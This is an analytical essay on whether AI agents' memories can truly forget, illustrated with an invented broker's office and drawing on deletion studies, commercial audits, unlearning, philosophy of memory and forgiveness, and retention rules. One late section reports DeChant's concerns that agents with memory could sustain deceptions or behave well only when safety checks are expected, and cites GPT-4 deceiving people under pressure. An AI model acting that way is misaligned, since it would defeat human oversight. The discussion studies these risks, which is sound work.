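Suppose Hannah Reid asks the broker to remove her name from everything the assistant can search, and the broker agrees. The manager deletes the March note from the assistant's memory, but her name probably remains in several other places.

### Where the copies are

Other programs have been using the note since March, and each may have made something from it. The table lists where the manager should check.

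| Where a copy may survive | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| The search index | Delete the entry, or recompute it from cleaned text |
| A monthly summary | Rewrite the summary without the note |
| A rule drawn from the episode | Take out any details that point to Reid, or drop the rule |
| Saved files, such as an incident report | Delete each file separately |
| Backups | Wait for them to expire |
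| The weights of a model trained on the note | Retrain the model without it |

A delete command usually affects only one record. Anthropic's developer page *Delete a Memory* describes a command that removes a single memory with a given ID. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not delete a file that the user saved separately. If a business customer deletes such a file, OpenAI's backups may keep it for up to 30 more days.

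Backups matter less than the other copies because an assistant doesn't normally search them. But if the office restores its system from a backup after a crash, the March note will come back. The broker should keep a list of only the ID numbers of deleted notes and repeat the deletions after any restore.

### What survives when only the original goes

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can reveal a secret after the message containing it is deleted. For each of 200 invented users, the researchers built two versions of the agent's memory. In one, the user told the agent a secret code, the system copied the stored messages into a summary, and the researchers deleted the message with the code. The other went through the same steps with a harmless message in place of the secret. The researchers then asked both agents for the code. Lucky guesses should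 be equally common in both versions, so any difference in how often the agents gave the code must come from the deleted message.

The agent that had seen the secret gave the exact code in 68% of cases, and the other agent never did. With another 200 users, whose codes followed different templates, the rate was 64%. When the memory contained only separate messages and no summary, deleting the message worked every time.

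The 68% figure measures how often a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could find the code and repeat it. The "summary" was all the messages joined together, so the contents of the deleted message always survived. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real products leave copies behind.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested real summaries in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They hid random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' old chats and tried to extract them, for example by asking directly or by posing as a developer. When the memory stored the users' own words, the Gemma 3 12B model revealed 73% of the codes. When the memory stored only a summary of the key facts from each chat, the model revealed 29%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. Results for GPT-4o-mini were very similar.

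The researchers then deleted the codes in several ways and measured the share they could still extract, which they called the Forgetting Residue Score. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| What the system deleted | Memory of users' own words | Memory of key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
| The original text only | 0% | 21% |
| The original text and the copy in the summary | 0% | 0% |

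The memory leaked less when it was summarised, but if a code got into a summary, deleting the original made no difference. For the last row, rewriting the summary from cleaned text, dropping the summary, and replacing the code with a redaction marker all worked. A marker does reveal that something is missing, as did the Kansas records that still listed a prison stay after the conviction had been removed.

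This part of the study used only 50 chat histories, so a result of zero failures is encouraging but doesn't prove that a method always works. A method that fails in 6% of histories would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 50.

Summarising would probably give much weaker protection with harm records. A summary would normally leave out a random code, but a summary of March ought to include "sent Hannah Reid's medical report to the wrong client". Chen and colleagues also counted only exact copies, so a summary that described the episode in different words would have passed their test.

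### Repairs at different stages

Saleh and colleagues tested two repairs. The first finds every summary that drew on the deleted record, removes it, and rebuilds it from the remaining records. The agent never revealed a code after this repair. But the method needs a complete list of what went into each summary, which the test system was designed to keep. Ding and colleagues warned that in many real systems, the links between summaries and their sources get lost. The broker's supplier has to start recording these links before the assistant writes its first summary, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

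The other repair is a filter on new memories. An agent that finds a deleted fact in an old summary may mention it in an answer and then save the answer as a new memory. Saving the answer made the problem worse for Qwen2.5-7B. In the 76 cases where the model had revealed the code, it repeated the code in a later session 64 times when the answer was not saved and all 76 times when it was. Saving had no clear effect on two other models.

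The filter blocked these new copies by comparing each proposed memory with a coded fingerprint of the deleted text. It did not remove copies already in the memory, and it matched only the exact wording, so a filter that blocked "Hannah Reid" would let "H. Reid" through. Rebuilding the summaries is therefore much more important, and the filter is useful mainly as a second defence.

The broker can check a deletion by opening a new session and asking about the episode. In the AfterDeleteBench tests, 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came on the first question. A person should read the answers rather than leave the check to a program. At one point two models had an official score of zero, even though about three quarters of their replies contained the code, because they had put it in a part of the reply that the scoring program did not check.

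### Telling an agent to forget

The manager might tell the assistant to forget about Reid. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) compared this with editing a model's memory of a conversation. As a model reads, it converts the text into numbers that it uses to produce later answers. Ramesh modified Gemma 3 to track which numbers came from which exchange, so that the system could exclude one exchange on request.

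In 96 test conversations, the model disclosed the answer it was supposed to forget 54 times when Ramesh only told it to forget, and 15 times when he edited its memory. When Ramesh had the model reread the conversation without that exchange, it still gave the answer 13 times, because it could sometimes guess the answer or find support for it elsewhere. The edit therefore worked almost as well as never storing the exchange, and far better than the instruction.

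In one conversation, a user first mentioned a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updated the amount to $400,000. Ramesh deleted the update. The edited model answered $350,000, while the model that had only been told to forget the update still answered $400,000. The edited model did what the user had asked, but deleting one record at a time can make a model fall back on outdated information. If the office deletes the message in which the insurer agreed to pay Paul Dorn's claim, the assistant may go back to treating him as a customer with an open dispute.

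Ramesh calls this deletion auditable because a separate calculation can confirm that the system made the edit correctly, and the edit passed that check almost perfectly. But the deleted exchange had already influenced how the model processed later text, and the edit did not undo that influence.

An attack that examined the model's answer probabilities could still detect traces of a deleted record. The attack had to distinguish an edited memory from one that had never held the record, a task where random guessing would succeed half the time. For 16 records tested separately, it succeeded between 53% and 73% of the time. In a smaller test, the edit made the deleted answer less likely than if the model had never seen it, and an unusually low probability can also reveal a deletion.

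Few people who deal with the broker could carry out such an attack, since it requires access to the model's probabilities and examples for calibration. The attack would matter more if the existence of a record were itself damaging and a skilled attacker wanted to prove it. It is easier for the broker to delete the exchange and have an unmodified model reread the rest of the conversation. In Ramesh's tests, editing took about 25 seconds and rereading took 0.7 seconds. Rereading also removes the information more thoroughly, as long as the office has deleted any later message that repeats it.

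### What commercial agents still reveal

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five commercial products in June and July 2026 for *FORGETMENOT*. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, including health problems and criminal records, and worked these details into chats. In some accounts the details came up in ordinary requests, while in others the user pasted in text containing cues such as "remember", which can lead an agent to save things the user never meant it to keep. The researchers then deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute directly. The table shows how often the answers disclosed it.

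| Agent | After ordinary chats | After pasted text with memory cues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Deletion seems to have had very little effect in Copilot after ordinary chats. With saved memory still on, Copilot had disclosed 24.8% and ChatGPT 35.0%. The information that survived deletion included health histories, drug use and experiences of harassment.

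The audit had no matching accounts that never received the details, so some of these answers may be guesses. The researchers chose unusual details to make guessing harder, but some, such as relationship status, are still fairly easy to guess. Guessing can't explain much of Copilot's 23.8%, though, because Copilot got only 1.9% right when asked about the same people in the other accounts. A failed or unfinished deletion is a more likely explanation.

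The audit's 48-hour window may also have been too short. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to reach all its systems, and it may take up to 30 days to erase a chat, so the audit doesn't show that the information is kept permanently. But some users need it gone the same day, for example if they are about to lend a family member their computer.

Users also can't rely on the list of memories that a product shows them. After ordinary chats, direct questions revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible list did. One direct question may not be enough to check a commercial product. When asked for a user's birth date, Copilot replied that it didn't have it, but then disclosed it in response to a different kind of prompt. In a separate test with memory switched on, Gemini included 71% of the attributes in emails to outsiders at least once, the kind of mistake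 that harmed Reid.

Claude's memory has changed since the audit. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the older version removed deleted chats from its summary within 24 hours. In the new version, a memory stays after the user deletes the chat it came from, until the user deletes the memory too. Users can read and edit every topic in the new memory, which gives them more control but also more work. Anthropic also lists information that Claude never saves to this memory, even on request, including criminal history. Never saving information is better protection than letting users delete it later, but the list doesn't mention accusations or threats.

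The companies keep other records for much longer. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says the company keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years after a user deletes them, though it disconnects them from the user's account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. But if automated systems flag a chat as breaking Anthropic's rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

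Records of suspected wrongdoing can last longest, for good reason. If deleting a chat also erased the flag, someone planning an attack could remove the evidence. But a score may outlast the text by five years, and once the text is gone, nobody can check whether the system mistook a short story for a threat. It would be fairer to delete the score no later than the text.

### When a lesson reveals the episode

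The assistant's lesson about checking addresses names nobody, so the broker may want to keep it after deleting the note. But a set of lessons can reveal an episode that no single lesson describes. Saleh and colleagues tested this with codes made of a region, a word and a number. They stored the three parts separately, so that the full code appeared nowhere, and supplied the rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, no model could give the full code, but the models still revealed the other two parts in at least two thirds of cases.

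In the office, one lesson might be about medical reports and another about clients with similar surnames. If both are dated the same day in March, a colleague who knows the client list could easily work out what happened and to whom. Removing the dates and the surname lesson would protect Reid, although a reader could still guess that the office had once misdirected a medical report.

The paired design of AfterDeleteBench suggests a good test for any lesson. If the assistant would have the same lesson had the episode never happened, the lesson reveals nothing about that episode.

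Lessons based on several cases are more likely to pass. In the guardrail system that Kim and colleagues built, a rule with exactly five supporting reports and no contradictions goes out of use if one report is deleted. Anyone who sees the rule in use can therefore infer that all five reports exist. With ten supporting reports, deleting one lowers the rule's confidence score only from 0.76 to 0.74, so the rule stays in use, and seeing it in use reveals very little about any one report. An operator that expects deletion requests should look for more supporting cases than the minimum.

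If a serious accident has happened only once, as in March, the manager can rewrite the lesson to give a more general reason, such as that mail programs often suggest the wrong address. Any office could adopt the rule for that reason. The manager should also remove the code that links the lesson to the deleted transcript, because it shows that the lesson came from an episode.

The deletion is incomplete, because the episode still affects what the assistant does. But stopping the address checks would not help Reid and might harm another client.

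Dorn has more reason to object to a lesson drawn from his case. Suppose the assistant has turned the June note into this rule: "If a customer with a refused claim asks when staff are working, alert the manager." The rule names no one, but if Dorn is the only such customer, it has the same effect as a flag on him. Deleting the note but keeping the rule would not change how the assistant treats him. The broker should check both a rule's wording and whom it affects.

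### Data in a model's weights

Deletion is much harder once a company has trained a model on an episode. The information is spread across the model's weights (the parameters set in training), so there is no separate entry to remove. *Unlearning* means making a model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to train the model again without the data, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answer.

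Ramesh points out that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it, so researchers test whether further training brings the answer back. Jarin and colleagues call reliable removal an open challenge. They quote the ICO, the UK regulator, which warns in draft guidance that correcting or erasing data "may not be possible without retraining the model".

Companies can at least keep deleted data out of future training. Anthropic does this with deleted chats, but they remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. If a chat used in that training contained Reid's medical details, deleting it now would not remove them from those models.

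This is a strong reason to keep harm records as text outside the model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, retraining the guard on past episodes cut unsafe outcomes further than written lessons alone did. The extra gain is worth having, but retraining is the hardest part of the system to undo. If the broker's supplier wants to train a guard on the office's episodes, it should first replace the names and medical details with invented ones.

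## What is owed to victims, wrongdoers and bystanders

Even if the broker's supplier could delete any record perfectly, the office would still have to decide which ones to delete. Paul Dorn may want the June note deleted, while the receptionist may want the office to keep it for as long as she works at the front desk. European law gives them both some rights, but in most disputes the broker has to weigh their interests against each other. Philosophers have long argued about these interests.

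### Whether anyone has a duty to remember

Margalit (2002), in *The Ethics of Memory*, starts from a newspaper story about an army officer who was criticised for not remembering the name of a soldier killed under his command. Margalit argues that whether forgetting is wrong depends on the relationship. We have *thick* relations with family, friends and others who share a past with us. Memory holds these relations together, so forgetting can be a kind of betrayal. We have *thin* relations with strangers, who may have nothing in common with us except being human. We owe them respect but very little remembering. The main exception is that we should remember crimes such as enslavement and mass extermination, which attack the idea of a shared humanity.

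On this view, the broker has almost no duty to remember what happened to Hannah Reid for its own sake, because she is a client and a misdirected medical report is not an atrocity.

In *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008), Blustein argues that remembering can be a duty even outside such extreme cases, and that forgetting the victims of injustice can be wrong, though other values and commitments limit the duty. He gives two kinds of reason for remembering the dead, which Hoskins explains in *Bound to Remember* (2009), a review of the book. *Consequentialist* reasons concern the good that remembering does, and *expressivist* reasons concern the attitude it expresses, such as love or respect.

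Both reasons could apply to a living victim. The office might keep an account of March because Reid may need it to claim compensation, or because destroying it would treat her injury as unimportant. But the expressivist reason supports permanent storage less than it seems to, because a file that nobody opens doesn't show Reid that her injury matters. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Forgiveness and Remembrance*, a review of a later book by Blustein, describes the same problem with monuments, since a community can open one and then do nothing more. Reid's main claim is for a person to tell her what happened, admit that the office was at fault and apologise. The record helps the office do this accurately and protects her if somebody later denies the mistake.

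The receptionist needs a warning as well as an acknowledgement. Her employer owes her the warning as part of its ordinary duty to protect staff, but only while the danger lasts. Her claim to an acknowledgement outlasts the danger, because it will always be true that Dorn threatened her. This is a reason to keep a closed record of the threat after the assistant stops using it.

### Why forgetting can be good for everyone

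Blanchette and Johnson argue in *Data retention and the panoptic society* (2002) that society gains from forgetting. Arguments about old records usually leave this out and weigh one person's privacy against everybody else's safety, and privacy tends to lose. Paper files took up space and were hard to search, so institutions forgot a good deal without meaning to. Cheap electronic storage often made remembering the default, in many cases without anyone deciding that it should. In 1997, for example, Swiss mobile phone users learned that their provider was keeping a record of their phones' locations for six to eighteen months.

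Blanchette and Johnson argue that people who expect every act to be held against them later will hesitate over everything they do. A democracy needs citizens who think critically and act on their own plans, and such people don't develop under constant observation. Americans also have a tradition of the fresh start, reflected in the laws on bankruptcy, juvenile crime records and credit reports. Bankruptcy benefits creditors as well as debtors. The sociologist Gary Marx warned that a society without fresh starts may create a class of permanently stigmatised people.

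The obvious reply is that people *should* hesitate before they threaten a receptionist, and Blanchette and Johnson partly agree. They write that people who never have to answer for their actions won't develop a sense of responsibility, and that a society has to balance accountability against the fresh start. Their argument is strongest when a record deters people who have done nothing wrong. If clients learn that the assistant permanently stores signs of anger, some may not complain about a claim that the insurer should have paid. Someone with violent thoughts may also keep them from a chatbot that might have suggested help.

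The records deter only people who know about them. The June note cannot have made Dorn hesitate, because he has never heard of it. Secrecy would remove the deterrent effect for a while, but it would also prevent him from correcting the note.

Blanchette and Johnson quote Westin and Baker, who in 1972 described a choice between a "forgive-and-forget" approach to records and a "preserve but evaluate" one. The second approach means keeping everything and judging its relevance each time. It works only if whoever judges can set an irrelevant record aside, and language models often can't.

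### The claim to be judged as one is now

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* (2009) is probably the best-known argument for digital forgetting. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, the book warns about outdated information taken out of context and photos that people can't forget because they remain online, and proposes expiry dates for information. The legal review site Jotwell says Mayer-Schönberger intends expiry dates as a way to start making forgetting the default again, not as a cure-all.

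The book opens with Stacy Snyder, a 25-year-old who had finished her teacher training in 2006. According to VPM's *Excerpt* (2009), her university refused her a teaching certificate because of a photo on her MySpace page that showed her in a pirate's hat, drinking from a plastic cup, with the caption "drunken pirate". This is a poor example of an old record, because MySpace was less than three years old. An expiry date would have helped her only if it had come very soon. Her real complaint is that the university drew a large conclusion from a trivial fact, which can happen on the day someone takes the photo.

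A more relevant case is that of Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist who has been barred from the United States since 2006, when a border guard searched for his name and found an article about his experiences with LSD in the 1960s. Mayer-Schönberger describes the drug use as an offence that Feldmar had thought "irrelevant to the person he had become". EPPC's *When Folly Is Forever*, a critical review from an American think tank, objects that Feldmar had himself kept his past in public view by writing about the drug at length as recently as 2001.

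The objection is a good reason not to blame digital memory for what happened, but it doesn't show that the guard's judgment was fair. The article was recent, but Feldmar's drug use dated from the 1960s and was little evidence of the risk he posed in 2006. A memory system can easily make the same mistake if it dates a record by when somebody last mentioned the episode. If the manager discusses Dorn's threat with the assistant next spring, the threat will still have happened in June.

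Jacquelyn Burkell, a Canadian researcher, gives another reason for forgetting in Western News. She argues that people construct their life stories by leaving some things out and emphasising others, and that they can't do this if they can never forget. This is plausible for a person's own photos and posts, but it is a much weaker reason to give Dorn control over what the receptionist remembers, because the threat is part of the receptionist's story too.

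### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers think Dorn might have a complaint even if nobody treated him differently. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. In one of their examples, someone with a drinking problem has been sober for eight months when another guest at a reception spills wine on their sleeve. At home, their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have started drinking again. The history and the smell would normally be decent evidence, yet the conclusion hurts, and the sober partner seems to deserve an apology for it. Basu and Schroeder conclude that a belief needs more evidence than usual when it could wrong someone.

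*Evidentialists* reply that evidence alone should settle what to believe. If the smell and the history make a relapse likely, the spouse is right to think it likely, and any wrong lies in what the spouse does next, such as accusing without asking first. This reply is more convincing when safety is at stake. If the receptionist needed extra evidence before she could believe that Dorn might be dangerous, she would run a greater risk to spare his feelings. It is better to estimate the danger as accurately as possible, then decide how to treat him based on the harm a mistake would do.

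But evidentialism is about what to believe given the evidence one has, not which evidence to keep. So an office can hold that only evidence should settle belief and still let an old note expire, much as a court can exclude some evidence and still expect the jury to reason well about the rest.

Both views also rule out the worst records. An evidentialist should reject the sentence "Dorn is violent" because a single email is not enough evidence that he is violent. A memory that holds only his threat is a biased sample, so it is unacceptable on both views.

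### Forgiving without forgetting

In the Bible, Jacob cheats his brother Esau out of their father's blessing, and Esau plans to kill him. Their mother, Rebecca, sends Jacob away until Esau's anger cools and he forgets what Jacob did. Margalit points out that if this works, Jacob will be safe but Esau will not have forgiven him, because forgiveness is a conscious decision and forgetting is involuntary.

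An office that loses the June note in a computer crash has therefore not forgiven anyone, and neither has one that deletes all its notes after 30 days. The office may treat Dorn as if it had forgiven him, but nobody has considered what he did and decided to let it go. If the note is restored from a backup, the office will suspect him again.

Margalit compares forgiving to crossing out a mistake in a manuscript instead of erasing it. The words remain legible, but the writer no longer uses them. Someone who forgives remembers the injury but stops treating it as a reason to be cold or hostile. Forgiving gives them what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls an *exclusionary reason*, a reason against acting for certain other reasons. Forgiveness also involves overcoming resentment, which takes time, and a person who decides to begin can't be sure of succeeding.

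According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Blustein also thinks forgiving requires remembering, because someone who doesn't remember an injury has nothing to forgive. Victims who respect themselves go on believing they deserved better, and prudent ones remember the wrong because forgetting it could expose them to another. The receptionist can therefore forgive Dorn and still want to know when he is coming to the office.

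She does not have to forgive him. In Margalit's view, offenders have no general right to forgiveness, even if they sincerely repent. If victims have any duty to forgive, they owe it to themselves, because resentment and the desire for revenge are poisonous to live with. So Dorn can't demand that she feel differently, though he can still demand that the office serve him fairly however she feels.

### Whether an agent can forgive

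The assistant cannot forgive Dorn on the receptionist's behalf. He threatened the people in the office, and only they can forgive him for that.

Suppose instead that he had abused the assistant itself. The manager could instruct it not to hold the abuse against him, which would resemble the policy that Margalit describes. The emotional part is less clear, because nobody has established that current models feel resentment, so the assistant may have nothing to overcome. The reviewer for Notre Dame suspects that feelings matter less than Blustein thinks. On this view, people plagued by angry memories may have fully forgiven an offender if they resolve to resist the anger and keep to that resolution. An agent could come closer to forgiving in this sense, but here the manager made the resolution and could reverse it by editing a line of text.

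*Pardon* is a more accurate word for what the office can do. A judge or king who pardons someone decides not to punish them, whatever anyone feels. The manager can decide that the June message will no longer count against Dorn, and the assistant can carry out that decision. If the assistant told Dorn "I forgive you" while the flag remained active, he would reasonably but wrongly assume the matter was over.

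Margalit uses the example of a jury that has heard inadmissible evidence. The judge can tell the jurors not to use it as a reason for their verdict, but can't stop it from influencing them. Telling the assistant to ignore the June note has the same weakness, but the manager, unlike the judge, can remove the note from the assistant's view. Margalit prefers crossing out to erasing partly because people cannot forget at will, and this reason does not apply to an agent. His other reason does apply to the people around it, because the receptionist needs to know what Dorn did to forgive him, and the manager needs to know it to pardon him. The office can therefore remove the note from the assistant's memory while the receptionist and the manager still remember what Dorn did.

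### One judgment in many places

A human grudge is limited because the person who holds it may soften, misremember or retire, and the offender can usually go elsewhere. But an agent can store Dorn's exact words, find them in a second and pass them to other agents, so a copy of the assistant that has never dealt with him can start out as wary as the one he threatened.

Sharing a judgment can do serious harm even if it doesn't create more mistakes. Suppose 10,000 harmless customers each apply to the same ten brokers, and each broker wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the brokers make their mistakes independently, almost certainly no customer is refused by all ten, but if they all rely on one shared flag, the same 1,000 customers are refused by every broker.

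| | Independent judgments | One shared flag |
|---|---|---|
| Total wrongful refusals | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Customers refused at least once | About 6,500 | About 1,000 |
| Customers refused by all ten brokers | Almost certainly none | About 1,000 |

The error rate is the same in both cases, and fewer people are even refused under the shared flag. But all ten brokers turn those people away, which leaves them with no insurance, whereas a customer refused by one broker can try another. Real brokers would fall somewhere in between because they share some prejudices. Even without sharing records, they could come close to the worse result if they all used the same model and it judged the same message the same way.

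A flag's meaning may also change as it spreads. In the Bible, God puts a mark on Cain after he murders his brother, so that nobody who meets him will kill him. Margalit observes that this protective mark later became the image of a criminal's permanent brand. If the broker writes "manager to answer Dorn" so that somebody sensible deals with him, another office may read it as a reason to turn him away. The original office can explain what the flag was for, but only if somebody asks.

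Exact memory can also help the person accused. After a few months of retelling, the staff may remember Dorn's email as a death threat, but the original text would show that he didn't threaten to kill anyone.

### What an agent remembers about itself

DeChant looks at a different danger, which is what an agent might do with memories of its own actions. An agent, like a person, can keep up a long deception only if it remembers both what it did and what it told people about it. It could also learn when safety checks usually happen and behave well only then. It might keep information that its user wanted to stay private, or draw the wrong conclusion from an episode. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. The next time the robot bakes, it goes into the neighbour's flat for sugar, because it has not understood that the owner asked first.

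The evidence on deception is thin. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But the scratchpad was for working through the task at hand, so it is a very crude proxy for a memory of past tasks.

DeChant thinks the same memories could make agents safer. People cannot watch everything an agent does, so they will need a reliable history to find out what it did and why. They could also add examples of bad behaviour to its memory as warnings. And they can withhold an agent's past from it more easily than most other information, because that past is not on the internet.

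Sealing the full account of March from the assistant, and leaving it only the lesson, could keep much of the benefit with less of the risk. People would still have the history they need for oversight, but the assistant couldn't use it to deceive them or evade checks. The assistant would also lose some detail useful for planning.

DeChant's rule that users should be able to delete an agent's memories is reasonable for a person's own secrets, but not for a record of harm to somebody else. If a household robot sees its owner hit his partner, the owner should not be able to erase the only evidence. It would be better to lock the record and let the partner release it to the police or a court. Giving the partner unlimited access isn't a good answer, since DeChant warns that people could use such robots to spy on others in the home.

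### How the answer changes with the person

An agent has the weakest claim to have its own misconduct forgotten. It has no job to lose or family to support, and nobody has shown that a record can harm it. It also can't answer for the mistake as a person would. Hoskins explains that, for Blustein, taking responsibility for one's past includes changing its meaning through present actions, as when "never try that again" becomes "try again, but don't make the same mistakes". An assistant's lesson may look very similar, but the broker still has to answer to Reid. The reason to limit records of an agent's mistakes is to protect the people named in them.

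A child who does wrong has the strongest claim to a fresh start. What someone did at 13 is a poor guide to how they will behave as an adult, and Burkell's argument about constructing one's own story applies most strongly to someone so young. Suppose a boy of 13 types a threat against a classmate into a school's tutoring agent. The classmate is a child too, so the school has to act that day. But no admissions agent should know about the threat when the boy later applies to university.

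If the child is the victim, however, there is a case for keeping the record. A girl who tells the tutoring agent that her father hits her needs help now, and may want evidence in ten years. She is too young to decide whether to give up that evidence. Parents usually make decisions about a child's data, but her father should not be able to delete this record.

Adult victims sometimes want the matter forgotten. Margalit discusses a case from Dostoyevsky in which a torturer has a boy torn to pieces by a dog. It would be hideous to tell the mother that she ought to forgive for her own sake. Telling her to forget if she can, so she can carry on with her life, might be useless but would not be hideous. Reid's injury is far smaller, but she too may simply want people to stop mentioning it. The office should apologise once, remove her name from the assistant's memory and not raise the subject again.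 Other clients still have a claim to protection from the same mistake, and keeping the lesson without her name can satisfy both her wish and their claim. If the receptionist forgives Dorn and wants to drop the matter, a colleague who takes over the front desk next month may still need the warning.

The case is harder when she wants the note kept and Dorn wants it deleted. Much of this conflict disappears once the office considers what each of them can fairly claim. She can claim an honest account of what happened and protection while he may be dangerous, but not that he should wait longer for a letter or pay more for his insurance. Margalit warns that memory "breathes revenge as often as it breathes reconciliation", and an office should not let its files be used for revenge. Dorn can claim fair treatment and a fresh look at the risk as time passes, but he can't require her to act as if he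 had never written to her.

Her claim and his still conflict over precautions that protect her but burden him. When the danger is uncertain, her claim should prevail if the burden on him is small. If a manager has to read his question about her working days, he waits a few hours longer, whereas an attack could kill her. His claim should prevail when the precaution does not make her safer, as with refusing to renew his policy. The answer is less clear if he asks for an appointment at the office. A telephone call would be safer for her, but it may not work for him if he has trouble hearing or needs help with a form. The manager could see him on a day when she is not there.

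Bystanders have the simplest claim. Hannah Reeve only received an email that the office should not have sent, so nothing in the record should change how the assistant treats her. The person who reports an episode is harder to protect. If Dorn gets a copy of his file, he may learn that the receptionist accused him of shouting at her on the phone. The office could remove her name, but if she is the only person who answers the phone, he will still know who accused him. The manager should talk to her before releasing anything, and should not promise anonymity the office can't provide.

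## Choosing how long a record should last

With each year that passes without another incident, the receptionist needs a warning about Paul Dorn less, and Dorn has a stronger claim to ordinary treatment. At some point the assistant should stop using the June note. The manager could set an expiry date for the note, have the assistant gradually give it less weight, or review the case periodically. Courts, hospitals and lenders have used rules like these for decades, and researchers have recently tested several ways for agents to forget.

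### Periods already in use

| Record | How long it counts |
|---|---|
| Strike against a YouTube channel | 90 days |
| Violence flag in a US veterans' hospital | Until staff remove it, with a review at least every two years |
| Unpaid debt in Sweden | 3 years |
| Misdemeanor conviction in New York | 3 years |
| Unpaid debt in the US | 7 years |
| Most felony convictions in New York | 8 years |
| Bankruptcy in the US | 10 years |

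No shared theory explains how long records are kept. Countries' rules on bad debts vary widely, which Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, take as a sign that nobody agrees on the best period.

New York's rules are a good model for the broker. The period before a record is sealed depends on the seriousness of the crime, and starts when the person leaves prison, or at sentencing if there was no prison term. According to the law's text on the New York State Senate website, a new conviction before the sealing date restarts the period. Some records, including those of sex offences, are not sealed. Some organisations can see sealed records, and LawHelpNY's *New York's Clean Slate Act and Sealing Convictions* lists the police, schools, nursing homes, Uber and Lyft among them.

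The state also has an older procedure that people must apply for. According to New York Courts' *Sealed Records*, applicants need ten years without a crime and no more than two convictions, and a judge can still refuse. The newer law requires no application, but it depends on software that the courts have until November 16, 2027 to finish. The courts promise to provide a form by that date for people whose records the system has missed. An agent's expiry rule could also miss some notes. Dorn would be unlikely to notice, so the office should check that expired notes are no longer in use.

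A fixed expiry date is predictable and takes little work to administer, and a manager who dislikes Dorn can't quietly extend it. But it ignores most of what has happened since the flag was set. A periodic review can take that into account if somebody does it properly. However, a reviewer who drops a flag just before an attack will get the blame, while nobody may notice a flag that stays too long, so reviewers have a reason to renew. If they renew nine flags out of ten each year, 59% will survive five annual reviews. It is safer to let a flag end by default and make the reviewer justify an extension.

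### Why fading suits preferences better than threats

Developers of agents often prefer gradual decay. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes forgetting based on a memory's age, on how often the agent uses it, and on its importance. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, use a standard formula for decay with age:

retention = exp(−λ*t*)

Here *t* is time and λ is the rate of decay. If λ is 0.69 a year, the memory loses half its remaining weight every year, so it has a quarter left after two years and an eighth after three.

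This works well enough for a taste in restaurants. It works less well for a threat, because a model either receives the note or doesn't. Even at an eighth of its original weight, the June note may come first in a search if the memory contains little else about Dorn. The assistant could then be as guarded with him in the third year as in the first. The office also couldn't tell him when the note will stop affecting how the assistant treats him.

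Many systems also measure *t* from the last time the agent used the memory, rather than from the event. The system in *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) scores each stored item by how recently and how often the agent used it, how many other items it connects to, and its age. Recent use adds up to 0.35 to the score, an amount that halves every 90 days after the last use. The system deletes items that score below 0.10. If Dorn writes once a month and the system retrieves the June note each time, recent use alone adds at least 0.27, so the system will never delete the note, however friendly his messages are. The record of a serious accident that nobody has looked up for a year gets only 0.02 from recent use, and the system may well delete it.

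For a person flag, the clock should start at the incident, and only another incident should restart it. Merely reading the note should not.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible curve based on the Weibull distribution, exp(−(*t*/η)^κ), in which η sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is above 1, the weight stays high at first and drops later, which might suit a threat connected with a court case due next year. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) vary the decay rate with the type of memory, an idea they take from scrub jays. Removing the decay made their system's advantage 5.7 times smaller on a test with unfamiliar time intervals. Varying the rate by type of memory is a good idea, but nobody has measured how it should vary for threats.

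### What happens when agents forget

Most experiments on forgetting test whether an agent can store less and still do its job, and it usually can. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) gave an agent simulated household tasks and limited it to 50 memories. In one condition, Reddy added three misleading records of failed attempts for every real memory.

| What the agent could remember | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 100 | Tasks completed with misleading records, out of 100 |
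|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86 | 88 |
| Everything | 97.5 | 95 |
| The newest 50 memories | 96 | 94 |
| The 50 with the best scores | 97.5 | 96 |

The results on ordinary tasks are averages of two runs. Any memory was better than none, but the differences between the three kinds could be due to chance. When there were misleading records, however, keeping only the newest memories reduced the share of retrieved memories that were relevant from 15.8% to 3.8%.

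The scoring system did better on that measure, but it would be a bad choice for harm records because it gives memories of failure lower scores. At the broker's office, the March note would be among the first records deleted. Gu and colleagues' system has a similar drawback because it deletes hazardous content for security reasons. In a test on data from a China Mobile assistant, it removed all the hazardous content. A written threat could easily count as hazardous, and the office would lose its evidence. The system also kept "more than 70%" of high-value business content, so it may have lost nearly 30%.

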